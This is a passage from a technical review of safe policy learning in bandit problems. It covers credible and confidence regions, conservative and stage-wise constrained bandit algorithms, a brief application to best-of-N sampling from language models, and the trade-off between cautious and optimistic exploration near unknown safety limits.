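The findings are similar with 30 contexts and in a linear bandit with 100 arms and five parameters. In the linear bandit, safety requires an especially small sacrifice because each observation informs the estimates for all arms. Wan and colleagues also run two tests on MNIST. The first compares a decision tree and a logistic regression as policies for naming the digit in an image. The second is a linear bandit like Zhu and Kveton's. Safety losses are again close to zero.

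For the separate arms, however, the prior almost guarantees this result because it is centred on the true means. With ten observations per arm, the posterior standard deviation is 0.196, barely below the prior's 0.2. A 95% credible box extends 0.55 on either side of each posterior mean, which typically lies within 0.04 of the true mean. The box therefore contains the true rewards in nearly every run, not just 95% of them.

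An arm with a true mean of 0.9 has an interval of about [0.35, 1], and one with a true mean of 0.1 has about [0, 0.65]. These intervals loosen the constraint a little, but only because the prior already distinguishes good arms from bad ones. A Bonferroni box built from the same log would have a half-width of 3.28 for an arm with ten observations. After clipping, it would nearly always be the whole cube [0,1]^10, so the operator would have to use the no-data rule. Reducing the half-width to 0.5 would take about 430 observations per arm, or some 4,300 rounds in all, compared with the 100 in the log.

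Part of the advantage over mixing would remain, because the objective is tailored to the comparison even when the no-data rule applies. The simulation can't measure how much the log itself adds to that advantage.

Wan and colleagues measure safety by average loss, whereas δ limits how often the policy is unsafe. Suppose the policy fell short in one run out of ten, twice as often as δ allows, and lost 1% of a total reward of about 250 each time. The average loss would be 0.25, which would look negligible on a chart of total rewards. Testing the guarantee would require counting the unsafe policies and using priors whose centres differ from the true means by as much as the priors' standard deviations imply.

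## What it costs to cover all rewards at once

A policy's safety depends on one number, the gap r·w between its value and 90% of the baseline's. The regions described so far bound all the arms' rewards at once, including combinations of rewards that don't affect the gap. A policy that passes the test for a whole region is therefore usually safe with probability well above the stated 1−δ. The test also rejects policies whose risk is well below δ.

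### Five verdicts on one policy

In the running example, the policy (0.39, 0.30, 0.31) gives every arm a probability of at least 0.30. It would collect 1,000 new observations of its least-used arm in 3,333 rounds, compared with 3,743 for the best policy that is safe for the Bonferroni box. The first policy's w is (−0.15, 0.03, 0.22), and r·w is 0.031 at the sample means. The table shows the lowest value of r·w under each test.

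| Test | Lowest r·w | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| No-data rule (the whole cube) | −0.150 | Refuse |
| Bonferroni box | −0.015 | Refuse |
| Credible box | −0.003 | Refuse |
| Credible ellipsoid | +0.001 | Accept |
| One-sided posterior bound on the gap alone | +0.014 | Accept |

The last test uses the posterior distribution of the gap itself, which is Gaussian with mean 0.032 and standard deviation 0.011. With 95% probability, the gap is above 0.032 − 1.645 × 0.011 = 0.014. The policy fails the tests based on both boxes, even though the posterior probability that it is unsafe is only 0.2%.

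The ellipsoid test multiplies the same standard deviation by 2.80 instead of 1.645. A policy that barely passes has a 0.26% posterior probability of being unsafe, about a nineteenth of the 5% the operator was willing to accept. The Bonferroni box is stricter still, allowing for an error of 4.03 standard errors for this policy. An error that large would occur in about one log in 36,000 if the noise were Gaussian.

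The difference grows with the number of arms. For 1,000 arms, the ellipsoid's multiplier is 32.8, while the multiplier for a bound on one gap stays at 1.645. Changing the region's shape can't remove this difference entirely. Lobo, Zick and colleagues (2024) prove in *Percentile Criterion Optimization in Offline Reinforcement Learning* that, with enough data, every credible region for unknown transition probabilities must extend further in at least one direction than separate bounds require. The factor is the ratio of the two multipliers, which would be 1.7 for three arms and about 20 for 1,000.

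### Choosing before or after looking

If the operator chose the policy before seeing the rewards, a confidence bound on that policy's gap is enough. The uniform policy is a natural candidate for collecting data. With Gaussian noise, the one-sided 95% bound on its gap is 0.011, so the operator could adopt it and would need only 3,000 rounds. To keep the joint region as a fallback, the operator could split the 5% failure probability, with 4% for this test and 1% for the region.

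Like the 20 separate policy bounds discussed earlier, this bound is invalid if the operator used the same log to choose the policy. For example, suppose a site's current headline has a known click rate of 0.5, and a replacement must have a rate of at least 0.45. The site has tried 100 new headlines 100 times each, and all of them have a true rate of 0.42. A test at the 5% level wrongly approves a single headline chosen in advance 1.2% of the time. But an operator who tests the headline with the highest sample mean approves an unsafe one 71% of the time. Bounds that hold for all 100 headlines at once reduce this to about 0.5%.

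If the operator could combine even three arms using any weight vector w, then in 44% of logs, bounds of 1.645 standard errors would be wrong for at least one w. The ellipsoid's larger multiplier reduces this to 5%.

A credible bound on one gap remains valid after a search if the prior is correct, because its guarantee holds for each log separately. In the headline example, a prior that reflected the headlines' similarity would pull every estimate towards 0.42, and the operator would approve none of the headlines. The wide prior N(0.5, 0.2²) would hardly move the estimates, and the best-looking headline would pass about as often as before.

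### Regions shaped to the decision

Petrik and Russell use this property to build smaller regions. They argue that a joint region is too conservative because its guarantee covers every policy, although the operator will use only one. For a valid test of one policy, the region only has to contain some reward vector whose r·w is no higher than the 5% quantile of the gap's posterior distribution. It doesn't have to contain the true rewards.

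For the policy (0.39, 0.30, 0.31), the vector (0.509, 0.594, 0.329) is enough, since r·w there is 0.014. A region containing only this vector has zero posterior probability but still gives a valid bound for this policy, though it may be too lenient for others. Petrik and Russell's algorithm therefore starts with a small region and finds the best solution for it. If the region is too lenient for that solution, the algorithm enlarges the region and tries again. The loop may never finish, in which case they suggest using ordinary credible regions instead.

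With a Gaussian posterior, the ellipsoid with a radius of 1.645 posterior standard deviations gives exactly the right bound for every policy, so no loop is necessary. In the running example, this ellipsoid contains the true rewards with only 56% probability, but any policy that passes the test for it is safe with at least 95% posterior probability. The operator can use this ellipsoid with the same algorithms as the larger one.

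The gain can be larger when the posterior isn't Gaussian. Lobo and colleagues give an example in which a decision has three possible outcomes, worth 0.25, 0.25 and −1. The outcomes' probabilities have a Dirichlet posterior with parameters 10, 10 and 1, and the allowed failure probability is 20%. A joint credible region gives a lower bound of 0.025 on the expected return, while bounding the return alone gives 0.15 (the paper prints 0.17). Much of the uncertainty is about which of the first two outcomes is more likely, which doesn't affect the expected return because they are worth the same.

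Petrik and Russell tested their regions on a single decision with five possible next states, allowing a 5% failure rate. Over 200 simulated datasets, the bounds from joint regions were never too high, while those from the decision-shaped region were too high about 5% of the time, as intended. In problems with many successive decisions, even the decision-shaped regions never gave bounds that were too high, because the method divides the allowed failure rate δ among all combinations of state and action, which brings back some of the conservatism.

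Lobo and colleagues compute the posterior quantile separately at each state instead of using regions. In a pest-control problem with 50 states, their policy achieved a return of at least −4,577 with 95% probability, compared with −5,408 for the best method based on credible regions. In a small river-swimming problem, the two results were almost equal, at 68.5 and 67.9.

Both papers drew their test models from the assumed prior or posterior, so the experiments show the benefit when the prior is right. The extra width of a joint region also gives some protection when the prior is wrong. If a bad prior makes the posterior mean of the gap one standard deviation too high, a policy that barely passed the single-gap test is unsafe with a probability of 26% instead of 5%. For a policy that barely passed with the full ellipsoid, the probability is 3.6%. An operator who doubts the prior may therefore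 prefer the larger region.

### Bounds for a list of candidates

An operator who doesn't want to rely on a prior can limit the search instead. If the list of candidate policies is fixed beforehand, the operator needs valid bounds only for their gaps. With Gaussian noise and a Bonferroni correction, ten candidates require a multiplier of 2.58. If (0.39, 0.30, 0.31) is one of them, it passes with a bound of 0.0015. It would fail with a confidence ellipsoid centred on the sample means, where its worst case is −0.001.

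For three arms, this multiplier is smaller than the ellipsoid's as long as the list has at most 19 candidates. For 1,000 arms, the multiplier is 5.3 for a list of a million candidates and 32.8 for the ellipsoid.

The Bonferroni correction does not account for similar policies having similar errors. *Policy Learning with Confidence* (Chernozhukov, Lee and colleagues, 2025) uses the distribution of the largest standardised error on the list, which reflects this similarity. If all the candidates were nearly identical, the multiplier would be close to 1.645 however many there were. The paper's rule chooses the policy with the highest lower bound, which remains valid after the choice because the bounds hold for every policy on the list at once. The paper applies the rule to allocating public money among social programmes, where the programme with the highest estimated benefit may also have the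 least precise estimate.

Sometimes the order of the candidates makes a correction unnecessary. Suppose the operator plans to move probability from arm 1 to arm 3 in steps of 0.01. The true gap changes by the same amount at each step and starts at or above zero, so any unsafe policies come after all the safe ones. The operator tests each policy in turn with an uncorrected 5% test, stops at the first failure and adopts the last policy that passed. The operator can adopt an unsafe policy only if the first unsafe one passes its test, which happens with probability at most 5%.

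In the running example, with Gaussian noise, this procedure moves 0.27 from arm 1 to arm 3. The confidence ellipsoid would allow 0.20, the Bonferroni box 0.16 and the no-data rule 0.06. But the operator has to choose the direction before looking at the rewards and can't change it if the results are disappointing.

With held-out data, the operator can search freely on one part of the log and run a single test on the other. Keeping half of each arm's observations for the test makes the standard error √2 times larger, which is equivalent to using a multiplier of 2.33 on the full log. Suppose the noise is Gaussian and the true means equal the sample means. If the operator chooses (0.39, 0.30, 0.31) from the search, it passes the held-out test in 61% of logs. On the full log, it would pass 86% of the time if the operator had fixed it in advance, 46% of the time with the confidence ellipsoid, and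 9% of the time with the Bonferroni box. Splitting therefore approves this policy more often than either region does, but the operator has only half the data for the search and may choose a worse policy.

*SNPL* (Cho, Pop and colleagues, 2025) compares data splitting and Bonferroni bounds with a third method, which uses the whole dataset both to shorten the list of candidates and to test those that remain. It adds random noise to each candidate's lower bound in turn and keeps those that exceed a similarly noisy threshold. The noise limits how much any single observation can affect the shortlist, so the final bounds need only a small correction for reusing the data.

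The paper's main test uses a randomised trial of text messages at a large technology company, with 2,949 candidate policies built from separate data. A policy must not reduce user retention or raise costs by more than 50%, and the allowed failure probability is 10%. The shortlist has at most ten policies, and by the paper's formula the correction lowers their allowed failure probability to about 8%. With Gaussian intervals and a union bound over both outcomes, the multiplier would fall from about 4.1 for the full list to 2.65 for the shortlist.

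With 12,000 observations and bounds valid for any sample size, the method recommended a new policy in 99% of runs, while none of the alternatives did so in more than 34%. Large-sample approximations were less reliable for data splitting, and with 500 observations or fewer, up to 44% of the new policies that data splitting recommended were unsafe.

The advantage depends on the candidates' effects being small relative to the noise. In a simulation with larger effects and 2,500 policies, Cho and colleagues' method recommended a new policy in 20% of runs, compared with 54% for Bonferroni bounds and 51% for splitting the data and using a quarter of it for the search. When many policies clearly pass, the noise added to the shortlist can lower the chance of a recommendation more than avoiding the correction raises it.

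Best-of-N sampling from language models is a case where an operator may need a list. A language model writes N responses to a prompt, and a second model picks the one it scores highest. There are far too many possible responses for a region to cover all their rewards, but the operator may be considering only a few values of N. Increasing N always raises the expected score but may lower the true quality, because a larger N gives the scoring model more chances to overrate a bad response and pick it.

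*Efficient Best-of-N Policy Evaluation for Inference-Time Alignment* (Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much best-of-N sampling improves on a single response for each N, using logged responses with known rewards and extra responses sampled from the model. It chooses the N with the highest simultaneous lower bound on the improvement, or N = 1 if no bound is positive. In large samples, the choice is at least as good as N = 1 with probability at least 1−δ, which corresponds to the safety constraint with ε = 0.

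The method was tested on grade-school maths problems. In one test, higher scores were a poor guide to correct answers, and always using N = 256 often did worse than using N = 1. Choosing the N with the highest estimated value caused harm less often, and using the lower bounds reduced harm further. Large values of N are hard to approve this way because they can make a response up to N times as likely as it was under the original model, so a few logged responses may dominate the estimate. In a simulation, the 95% interval for the policy's value was 0.052 wide for N = 8 and 0.455 wide for N = 256.

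### Charging twice for the same error

Cho and colleagues and Schweisthal and colleagues both bound the difference between a candidate and the baseline directly. This avoids the double counting described in the first section, which can lower the bound more than using a joint region does. For the policy (0.39, 0.30, 0.31), the posterior standard deviation is 0.019 for the candidate's value and 0.014 for 90% of the baseline's value. The standard deviation of the difference is only 0.011, because much of the error cancels. Bounding the two values separately adds their standard deviations, giving 0.033. With the credible ellipsoid's multiplier, this reduces the lower bound on the gap from +0.001 to −0.060, a drop almost five times as large as the one from replacing the single-gap bound with the ellipsoid.

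Cheng gives the general formula for linear bandits. For a candidate with features x, a baseline with features x_b and an ellipsoid of radius β, separate bounds lower the result by

β(‖x‖_{V⁻¹} + (1−ε)‖x_b‖_{V⁻¹} − ‖x − (1−ε)x_b‖_{V⁻¹}).

This is never negative because of the triangle inequality. Cheng calls the direct bound on the difference a contrast certificate and tests it in simulations. In each of 200 rounds, a learner chooses among 32 new candidates and a baseline. The safety constraint applies to the running total, with ε = 0.05, and the learner uses the baseline if no candidate passes. The learner starts with 20 past observations, either of varied arms or of the baseline alone. The table shows how often the learner used the baseline and, in brackets, the learner's average reward as a multiple of the baseline's.

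| Method | Varied past data | Baseline data only |
|---|---|---|
| Separate bounds | 88.2% (1.008) | 94.1% (1.001) |
| Contrast certificates | 19.4% (1.056) | 91.8% (1.001) |
| Contrast certificates with refresh | 0.5% (1.061) | 12.1% (1.019) |
| No safety constraint | 0% (1.061) | 0% (1.027) |

Bounding the difference directly removes most of the unnecessary caution when the past data are varied. It helps much less when the learner has observed only the baseline, because most of the uncertainty then concerns features that the baseline lacks, leaving little shared error to cancel.

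The refresh addresses a related loss over time. Without it, the learner adds up the lower bounds from each round, so loose bounds from early rounds permanently lower the total. With it, the learner also computes one lower bound on the sum of all the gaps so far from its current region, and keeps the higher of the two totals. New data can then improve the bounds on old decisions, and errors from different rounds can partly cancel.

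In Cheng's simulations, the safe methods never violated the constraint, while the unconstrained learner violated it in 16.4% of the runs that started with baseline data only. But the safe methods had the correct linear model and noise scale, and the ellipsoid contained the true parameters in every run that Cheng checked. The simulations therefore measure how much caution each method avoids, not what happens when the region misses the true rewards.

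## Learners that rebuild the region as they act

A policy computed once from a fixed log must be as cautious as that log requires, but a learner that keeps acting can add each new reward to the log, recompute the region C and choose again. As C shrinks, more policies pass the safety test, so some of the early caution is temporary. The remaining loss is usually measured as regret over T rounds, here relative to always making the best safe choice.

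### One region with two uses

The learner relies on the region in every round, so the region must contain the true rewards in all rounds at once with probability at least 1−δ. The self-normalised bounds described earlier guarantee this even though the learner's choices depend on past rewards.

The learner uses the lowest plausible rewards to decide which policies are safe, as before, and the highest plausible rewards to choose which safe policy to try. An arm whose highest plausible reward is large is either good or poorly known, so choosing it brings a high reward or useful data. Researchers call this principle optimism in the face of uncertainty.

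Suppose a learner collected the running example's log adaptively. The intervals for the three arms are then [0.419, 0.581], [0.488, 0.712] and [0.213, 0.587]. Arm 2 has the highest upper end, so an optimistic learner would pick it every time without the safety test. That policy narrowly fails the test because its worst-case value of r·w is −0.010. The safe policy with the highest plausible value is about (0.011, 0.899, 0.090), which picks arm 2 in about 90% of rounds. If the sample means stay the same, roughly 100 more rounds narrow the intervals enough for the learner to pick arm 2 every time.

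If the region misses the true rewards, the learner may overrate a poor arm and do harm by choosing it, but the resulting rewards tend to correct the estimate. Underrating a good arm, as happens when a prior is too pessimistic, can last longer because the learner may avoid the arm and never observe the rewards that would correct the estimate.

### A running budget against the baseline

In the conservative bandits of Wu and colleagues, the safety constraint applies to the learner's running total. *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* extended this constraint from separate arms to linear bandits with an algorithm called CLUCB. When the baseline's value is known, CLUCB takes these steps in each round:

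1. Compute the region from all the rewards so far.
2. Find the arm with the highest plausible reward.
3. Add the baseline's known reward for every round that used the baseline to the lowest plausible total for all other rounds, including the proposed one.
4. Choose the proposed arm if this sum is at least 1−ε times the baseline's total. Otherwise choose the baseline.

Suppose the baseline is known to earn 0.52 per round and ε = 0.1. Each round on the baseline adds 0.052 to the budget. A new arm might earn nothing, so trying it uses 0.468 of the budget, and the learner must play the baseline nine times first. If later data raise the lower end of the arm's interval to 0.3, each try uses 0.168. Once the lower end reaches 0.468, trying the arm uses none of the budget.

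For K separate arms and a baseline with mean reward r_0, the regret is, apart from logarithmic factors, of the order

√(KT) + K/(ε r_0).

The first term is the usual regret from learning which arm is best, and the second is the regret added by the safety constraint. Zhu and Kveton note that a lower bound by Wu and colleagues matches this expression up to logarithmic factors. With three arms and the values above, the second term is 58, while the first is 17 over 100 rounds and about 1,700 over a million. Reducing ε to 0.01 makes the second term ten times larger.

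A running total has the weakness that the learner can build up a surplus and use it all at once. After 10,000 rounds on the baseline, the budget is 520, enough to choose an arm with zero reward more than 1,100 times in a row. A company that cares only about total revenue might accept this, but a hospital could not.

### SafePE: updating the policy in phases

CLUCB may change its choice in every round, which is difficult for companies whose systems can't process rewards and redirect traffic that quickly. Zhu and Kveton address this with Safe Phased-Elimination, or SafePE, which applies their method for a fixed log repeatedly. It uses the same running-total constraint and assumes that the default arm's mean reward is known. Each phase has these steps:

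1. Use the previous phase's data to compute an interval for each arm.
2. Find the policy that is safe for every reward in the resulting box and gives the highest minimum probability to the new arms still under consideration.
3. Turn the policy's probabilities into numbers of rounds, and play each arm in one block, starting with the default arm.
4. Drop any new arm whose sample mean is more than 2 × 2⁻ʰ below the best, where h is the number of the phase.

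The learner has no data in the first phase, so with ε = 0.1 and three new arms, it plays the default arm in 90% of the rounds and each new arm in 3.3%. As the intervals narrow, the default arm's share falls. It reaches zero once the lower ends of the remaining arms' intervals average at least 0.9 times the default arm's reward.

The learner changes policy on the order of K log T times. For a million rounds and three new arms, there are at most 21 phases of four blocks each, so the learner changes arms at most 84 times. The regret bound has the same form as the one for conservative bandits.

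Working in phases also lets the learner use ordinary intervals instead of self-normalised ones, because it fixes the number of rounds for each arm before the phase begins. However, the paper's intervals are much wider than necessary. Their half-width is √(log(KT⁴/δ)/n), which for a million rounds, three arms and δ = 0.05 is about five times that of the Bonferroni box. A union bound over 21 phases would widen the box by only 28%.

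The order of the blocks also matters, because Step 2 guarantees safety on average over the phase but the constraint applies after every round. Suppose the default arm earns 0.5, the required level is 0.45, and two new arms have lower ends of 0.25 and 0.70. The new arms' lower ends average 0.475, so the policy can give each arm half the phase. If the weaker arm comes first and really earns 0.25, the running total falls below the required total during the first half, unless earlier phases left a large enough surplus. Zhu and Kveton put the default arm first but play the others in a fixed order. Playing all the arms in descending order of their lower ends would solve the problem, because the running average would then never fall below the phase average.

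### Budgets from pairwise preferences

Many systems learn from comparisons, for instance by showing a user two recommendations and recording which one they prefer. Developers also use this kind of feedback to fine-tune language models. *Conservative Dueling Bandits* (Deb, Ghavamzadeh and Banerjee, 2026) shows that a running budget needs a different design when the learner receives comparison feedback.

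Deb and colleagues assume that each item has a hidden utility and that the probability that one item beats another is a logistic function of the difference between their utilities. Adding the same constant to every utility changes none of these probabilities, so comparisons can't reveal the overall level. CLUCB's safety test needs a lower bound on total utility, and that bound may stay loose however many comparisons the learner collects. The learner then keeps choosing the baseline. Comparing the baseline with itself is a coin flip and provides no information. Deb and colleagues prove that regret can grow in proportion to the number of rounds, T, even when the baseline's utilities are known exactly.

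Their solution is to score each item by its probability of beating the best available item, so the best item scores 0.5. The running total of the better item's score in each pair must be at least 1−ε times the baseline's total. For linear utilities, the algorithm works as follows:

1. Discard items that are certainly worse than another item, according to an ellipsoid for the unknown parameters.
2. Among the remaining items, find the pair whose comparison is most uncertain.
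3. Compute an upper bound c on how far the utilities of these items fall below the best. The better item's score is then at least 0.5 − c/4.
4. Show the pair if the budget allows it. Otherwise, show the baseline with the remaining item whose comparison with the baseline is most uncertain.

Suppose the baseline's score is 0.4 and ε = 0.1, so the required score is 0.36 and each fallback adds 0.04 to the budget. A pair with c = 0.5 has a score of at least 0.375, so the learner can show it at any time. A pair with c = 1 has a guaranteed score of only 0.25, so showing it uses 0.11 of the budget, and three fallbacks are needed to cover that. Unlike rounds on a known baseline in an ordinary conservative bandit, these fallbacks still provide information, because the baseline is paired with an item the learner needs more data on.

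The regret grows roughly as √T, plus a term due to the safety constraint that does not depend on T. In simulations, the algorithm satisfied the constraint in every round, while the unconstrained version violated it early in nearly all settings.

The constraint applies only to the better item in each round, so a user may see one good answer and one bad one every time without any violation. The algorithm also needs to know the baseline's score, or at least bounds on it, which means knowing roughly how far the baseline is from the best item. An operator may know how users respond to the baseline but not how much better an untried item could be.

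Deb and colleagues also give a version for nonlinear utilities that replaces the ellipsoid with an error guarantee for an online prediction method. They cite work from 2025 that does the same for numerical rewards, so conservative learning no longer requires a linear model.

### A baseline constraint in every round

A stage-wise constraint must hold in every round, so the learner cannot use surplus reward from earlier rounds to offset a later shortfall. *Safe Linear Stochastic Bandits* (Khezeli and Bitar, 2020) gives the example of a clinical trial in which each arm is a mixture of treatments. The mean reward is linear in the mixture, and blending two arms gives another arm.

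Their algorithm, Safe Exploration and Greedy Exploitation (SEGE), starts with a baseline arm whose mean reward is known to be at least b_0. Every arm it chooses must have a mean reward of at least b, which is lower than b_0. In each round it does the following:

1. Estimate θ by regularised least squares and compute the ellipsoid.
2. Find the arm that would be best if the estimate were correct.
3. Choose that arm if its lowest plausible reward is at least b and the data cover every direction well enough. The second condition is that the smallest eigenvalue of V is at least a constant times √t.
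4. Otherwise, blend a small share of a random arm into a safe arm. The safe arm is the one with the highest lower bound, if that bound is at least b_0, and the baseline if not.

The random arm's share is small enough to keep the blend safe for any θ. In the paper's simulation, the arms form a disc of radius 1 and θ has length at most 1, so no two arms differ in reward by more than 2. The baseline's reward is 2.24 and the threshold is 80% of that, or 1.79. A blend can therefore fall up to 0.448 below the baseline, which allows a random share of 0.448/2 = 0.224.

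SEGE relies on the random blends for exploration and otherwise acts on its estimate, rather than choosing arms optimistically as CLUCB does. This saves computation, because finding the arm with the highest plausible reward in a continuous set can be extremely hard, while finding the arm with the highest lower bound is a convex problem.

SEGE's expected regret is at most of order √T log T, the same bound as for CLUCB. In 250 simulated runs, SEGE met the threshold in every round, while CLUCB fell below it early on. As a trade-off, SEGE's regret at first grew faster than CLUCB's.

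Khezeli and Bitar allow a different failure probability δ_t in each round and choose values that sum to δ when they want a guarantee for the whole run. Splitting δ this way is unnecessary, because the ellipsoid built with a fixed δ already contains the true parameter in all rounds at once with probability at least 1 − δ. Using the same δ throughout gives the same overall guarantee with narrower intervals in later rounds.

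Moradipari, Thrampoulidis and Alizadeh (2020), in *Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits*, reduce the number of fallback rounds from order √T to order log T. Their main algorithm is a version of Thompson sampling restricted to arms that are safe for every parameter in the confidence ellipsoid. When the data are still too sparse, it plays a slightly randomised version of the baseline.

The algorithm can stop falling back once the best arm is sure to pass the safety test. Suppose the best arm earns at least κ more than the baseline, whose reward is at least r_0. The best arm then exceeds the required level by at least κ + εr_0. If no arm has a feature vector longer than L, its lower bound is at most 2Lβ/√λ below its true reward, where β is the ellipsoid's radius and λ is the smallest eigenvalue of V. The best arm therefore passes as soon as

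λ ≥ (2Lβ/(κ + εr_0))².

The right side grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds T, and each randomised baseline round raises λ by a roughly constant amount on average, so about log T of these rounds are enough. The regret is of order √T log^{3/2} T, and an optimistic version reduces this to √T log T.

This argument works because the baseline constraint applies to the same reward that the learner maximises. The best arm always exceeds the required level by at least εr_0, even if the baseline is the best arm. If safety depends on something other than the reward, there may be no such margin.

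### An upper limit and a known safe start

A doctor choosing a dose wants a large benefit but must keep side effects within a limit. The best dose may be the one that just reaches that limit. For example, let the dose x be between 0 and 1, the mean side effect be ax, and the limit on that mean be 0.25. If a = 0.5, the highest safe dose is 0.5, but the doctor does not know a.

| What the doctor knows about a | Highest dose known to be safe |
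|---|---|
| At most 1 | 0.250 |
| At most 0.75 | 0.333 |
| At most 0.6 | 0.417 |
| At most 0.51 | 0.490 |

The first row is the safe start. Without any upper limit on a, no positive dose is known to be safe, and the doctor learns nothing about a from a dose of zero. With a safe start, the doctor can try doses up to 0.25, lower the upper limit on a and then raise the dose. Higher doses are also more informative. At a given noise level, estimating a to the same accuracy takes a quarter as many patients at a dose of 0.5 as at 0.25.

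*Linear Stochastic Bandits Under Safety Constraints* (Amani, Alizadeh and Thrampoulidis, 2019) studies a related problem in many dimensions. Action x has mean loss xᵀθ, and the learner must keep (Bx)ᵀθ below a limit c. The learner knows B and c but not θ. One motivating example is an electricity company that wants to reduce costs without overloading the grid. The learner never observes (Bx)ᵀθ, but its losses provide information about θ.

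Their algorithm, Safe-LUCB, has two phases:

1. For a fixed number of rounds, choose random actions that are safe for every θ of length at most S. These are the actions with ‖Bx‖ ≤ c/S.
2. In every later round, compute the ellipsoid for θ, keep only the actions that are safe for the whole ellipsoid, and choose the one with the lowest plausible loss.

The regret depends on the safety gap Δ, the distance between the limit and the value of (Bx)ᵀθ at the best action. Suppose Δ is positive and known. Then, up to logarithmic factors, the regret is of order √T, and the first phase must last a number of rounds proportional to 1/Δ² to ensure that the best action is permitted.

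If Δ is zero or unknown, the regret bound rises to T^{2/3}. After T′ rounds of exploration, the learner knows the position of the limit to within about 1/√T′. Staying on the safe side of it then adds about T/√T′ to the regret over the remaining rounds, and the exploration itself adds up to T′. The total is smallest when T′ is about T^{2/3}. For a million rounds, ignoring constants, the bound is 10,000 instead of 1,000. Amani and colleagues leave open whether the larger bound can be improved, but Moradipari and colleagues report that a modified version of their optimistic algorithm achieves √T log T in this setting.

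In many applications, side effects have their own unknown parameters, and the learner observes them separately from the benefit. Optimism about the benefit alone may then fail. Suppose drug 1 has a known benefit of 1 per unit and a highest safe dose of 0.4, so its maximum benefit is 0.4. Drug 2 has a benefit between 0.8 and 1.2 per unit. It is known to be safe up to a dose of 0.3 and might be safe up to 0.8. At the permitted dose, drug 2's benefit is at most 0.36, so the learner always chooses drug 1. It never learns whether higher doses of drug 2 are safe, though they could provide a benefit of up to 0.96.

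Safe-LUCB avoids this trap by exploring at random first. Safe linear Thompson sampling (Moradipari and others, 2021) instead draws its random reward vectors from a wider distribution, so that drug 2 sometimes looks better even at its permitted dose. *Directional Optimism for Safe Linear Bandits* (Hutchinson, Turan and Alizadeh, 2023) gives this method's regret as d^{3/2}√T for d parameters and T rounds, ignoring logarithmic factors.

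Their own algorithm, ROFUL, separates the choice of direction from the choice of dose:

1. Find all actions that might be safe, meaning that their lowest plausible side effect is within the limit.
2. Among these, find the action with the highest plausible benefit.
3. Scale this action down until its highest plausible side effect is also within the limit.

In the example, ROFUL aims for drug 2 at a dose of 0.8 and gives 0.3. Each such choice improves the estimate of drug 2's side effects, so the permitted dose can rise. The regret is of the order d√T, divided by the size of the limit. If the best direction is clearly better than the others, the learner chooses a wrong direction only about log² T times. (Hutchinson and colleagues also present an algorithm called Safe-PE, which is not the same as SafePE.)

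SafeOpt, which Sui and colleagues introduced in 2015, also grows a safe set when the reward is an unknown smooth function. A Gaussian process provides an interval for the reward at each setting. Starting from a few settings known to be safe, the learner adds neighbouring settings once their rewards are sure to exceed a threshold. It then tests the most uncertain setting among those that might be the best or might help enlarge the safe set. If an unsafe region surrounds the safe set, the learner will never reach a better setting on the other side. SafeOpt is guaranteed to converge, but according to Amani and colleagues it has no regret bound. Hutchinson and colleagues add that methods of this kind usually assume the best setting is strictly inside the safety limit.

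### Optimism about safety

All of these methods need a safe start that leaves some room for exploration. In *Doubly-Optimistic Play for Safe Linear Bandits*, Chen, Gangrade and Saligrama (2022) note that the regret bounds for cautious methods are inversely proportional to the size of the region known to be safe at the start. They propose a learner that needs no safe start because it is optimistic about safety as well as reward. In each round, it considers every action that is safe for at least one set of parameters in the region and chooses the one with the highest plausible reward. It can only choose a bad action if its data on that action are poor, so trying the action improves the estimates quickly.

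This learner will sometimes exceed the limit, so the paper measures both the total reward lost in rounds that earn less than the best safe action and the total amount by which actions exceed the limit. Rounds well below the limit do not reduce the second total.

The final version of this work, *Safe Linear Bandits over Unknown Polytopes* (Gangrade, Chen and Saligrama, 2024), proves that for every method there is a problem in which at least one of the two totals grows as fast as √T. This holds even if every clearly different alternative is much worse than the best action.

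The dose example shows why. Suppose the benefit equals the dose, and a is either 0.495 or 0.505, so the highest safe dose is 0.505 or 0.495 respectively. With ordinary noise, the doctor can't reliably tell the two cases apart in the first 10,000 rounds or so. If a is 0.495 and the doctor never gives more than 0.5, each round loses at least 0.005 in benefit, for a total of at least 50 over 10,000 rounds. If a is 0.505 and the doctor always gives at least 0.5, each round exceeds the limit by at least 0.0025, for a total of at least 25. Switching between the two strategies lowers one of these totals only by raising the other.

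Over a million rounds, the doctor could separate these two cases, but not two values of a that are ten times closer together. The regret per round is then ten times smaller, but there are 100 times as many rounds, so the total regret is ten times larger. This regret comes from not knowing exactly where the limit is. If the limit were known, the learner would only have to choose among a few clearly different doses, and its regret could grow as slowly as log² T.

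The main difference between the two approaches is which total they allow to grow. The table leaves out constants and some logarithmic factors.

| Approach | Known safe start | Lost reward | Total excess over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious about safety | Required | √T | 0, with high probability |
| Optimistic about safety | Not required | log² T | √T |
| Optimistic, counting only the excess beyond a fixed tolerance | Not required | log² T | log² T |

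The result in the last row is possible because the learner's error at the limit shrinks as it collects data. Once that error is smaller than the tolerance, further small violations no longer count. The same tolerance would help a cautious learner much less, because that learner must still spend a long time near its safe start.

Chen, Gangrade and Saligrama argue that small violations are often harmless. A slightly larger drop in a patient's liver score has almost the same effect on health, and engineers build safety margins into their designs. The limit also applies to a mean, so individual patients can have severe side effects even at a permitted dose.

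These arguments support tolerating small violations, but the first violations may be large. With no data, a could be below 0.25, so a dose of 1 might be safe, and an optimistic learner would give the first patient that dose. If a is 0.5, the mean side effect is twice the limit. A cautious learner would start with a dose of 0.25. Optimism about safety therefore better suits cases where even the worst permitted action does limited harm, such as website tests. In a drug trial, doctors would first need to restrict the doses to a range in which mistakes are tolerable, which reintroduces a weaker form of the safe-start requirement.

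The difficulty of locating the limit also affects learners designed only to find the best safe policy, regardless of the reward earned during learning. In *Safely Optimal* (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026), Das, Azize and Basu show that identifying this policy exactly is statistically unstable when the constraints are unknown. They therefore aim for a safe policy whose reward is within a chosen distance of the best. Their method, PRUNE, repeatedly estimates the rewards and costs, uses the estimates to decide which arms to sample, and stops when it can recommend a policy with the required confidence. The number of samples it needs approaches the theoretical minimum as the required confidence increases. Protecting the people who take part in a trial also requires limits on the choices made during learning.
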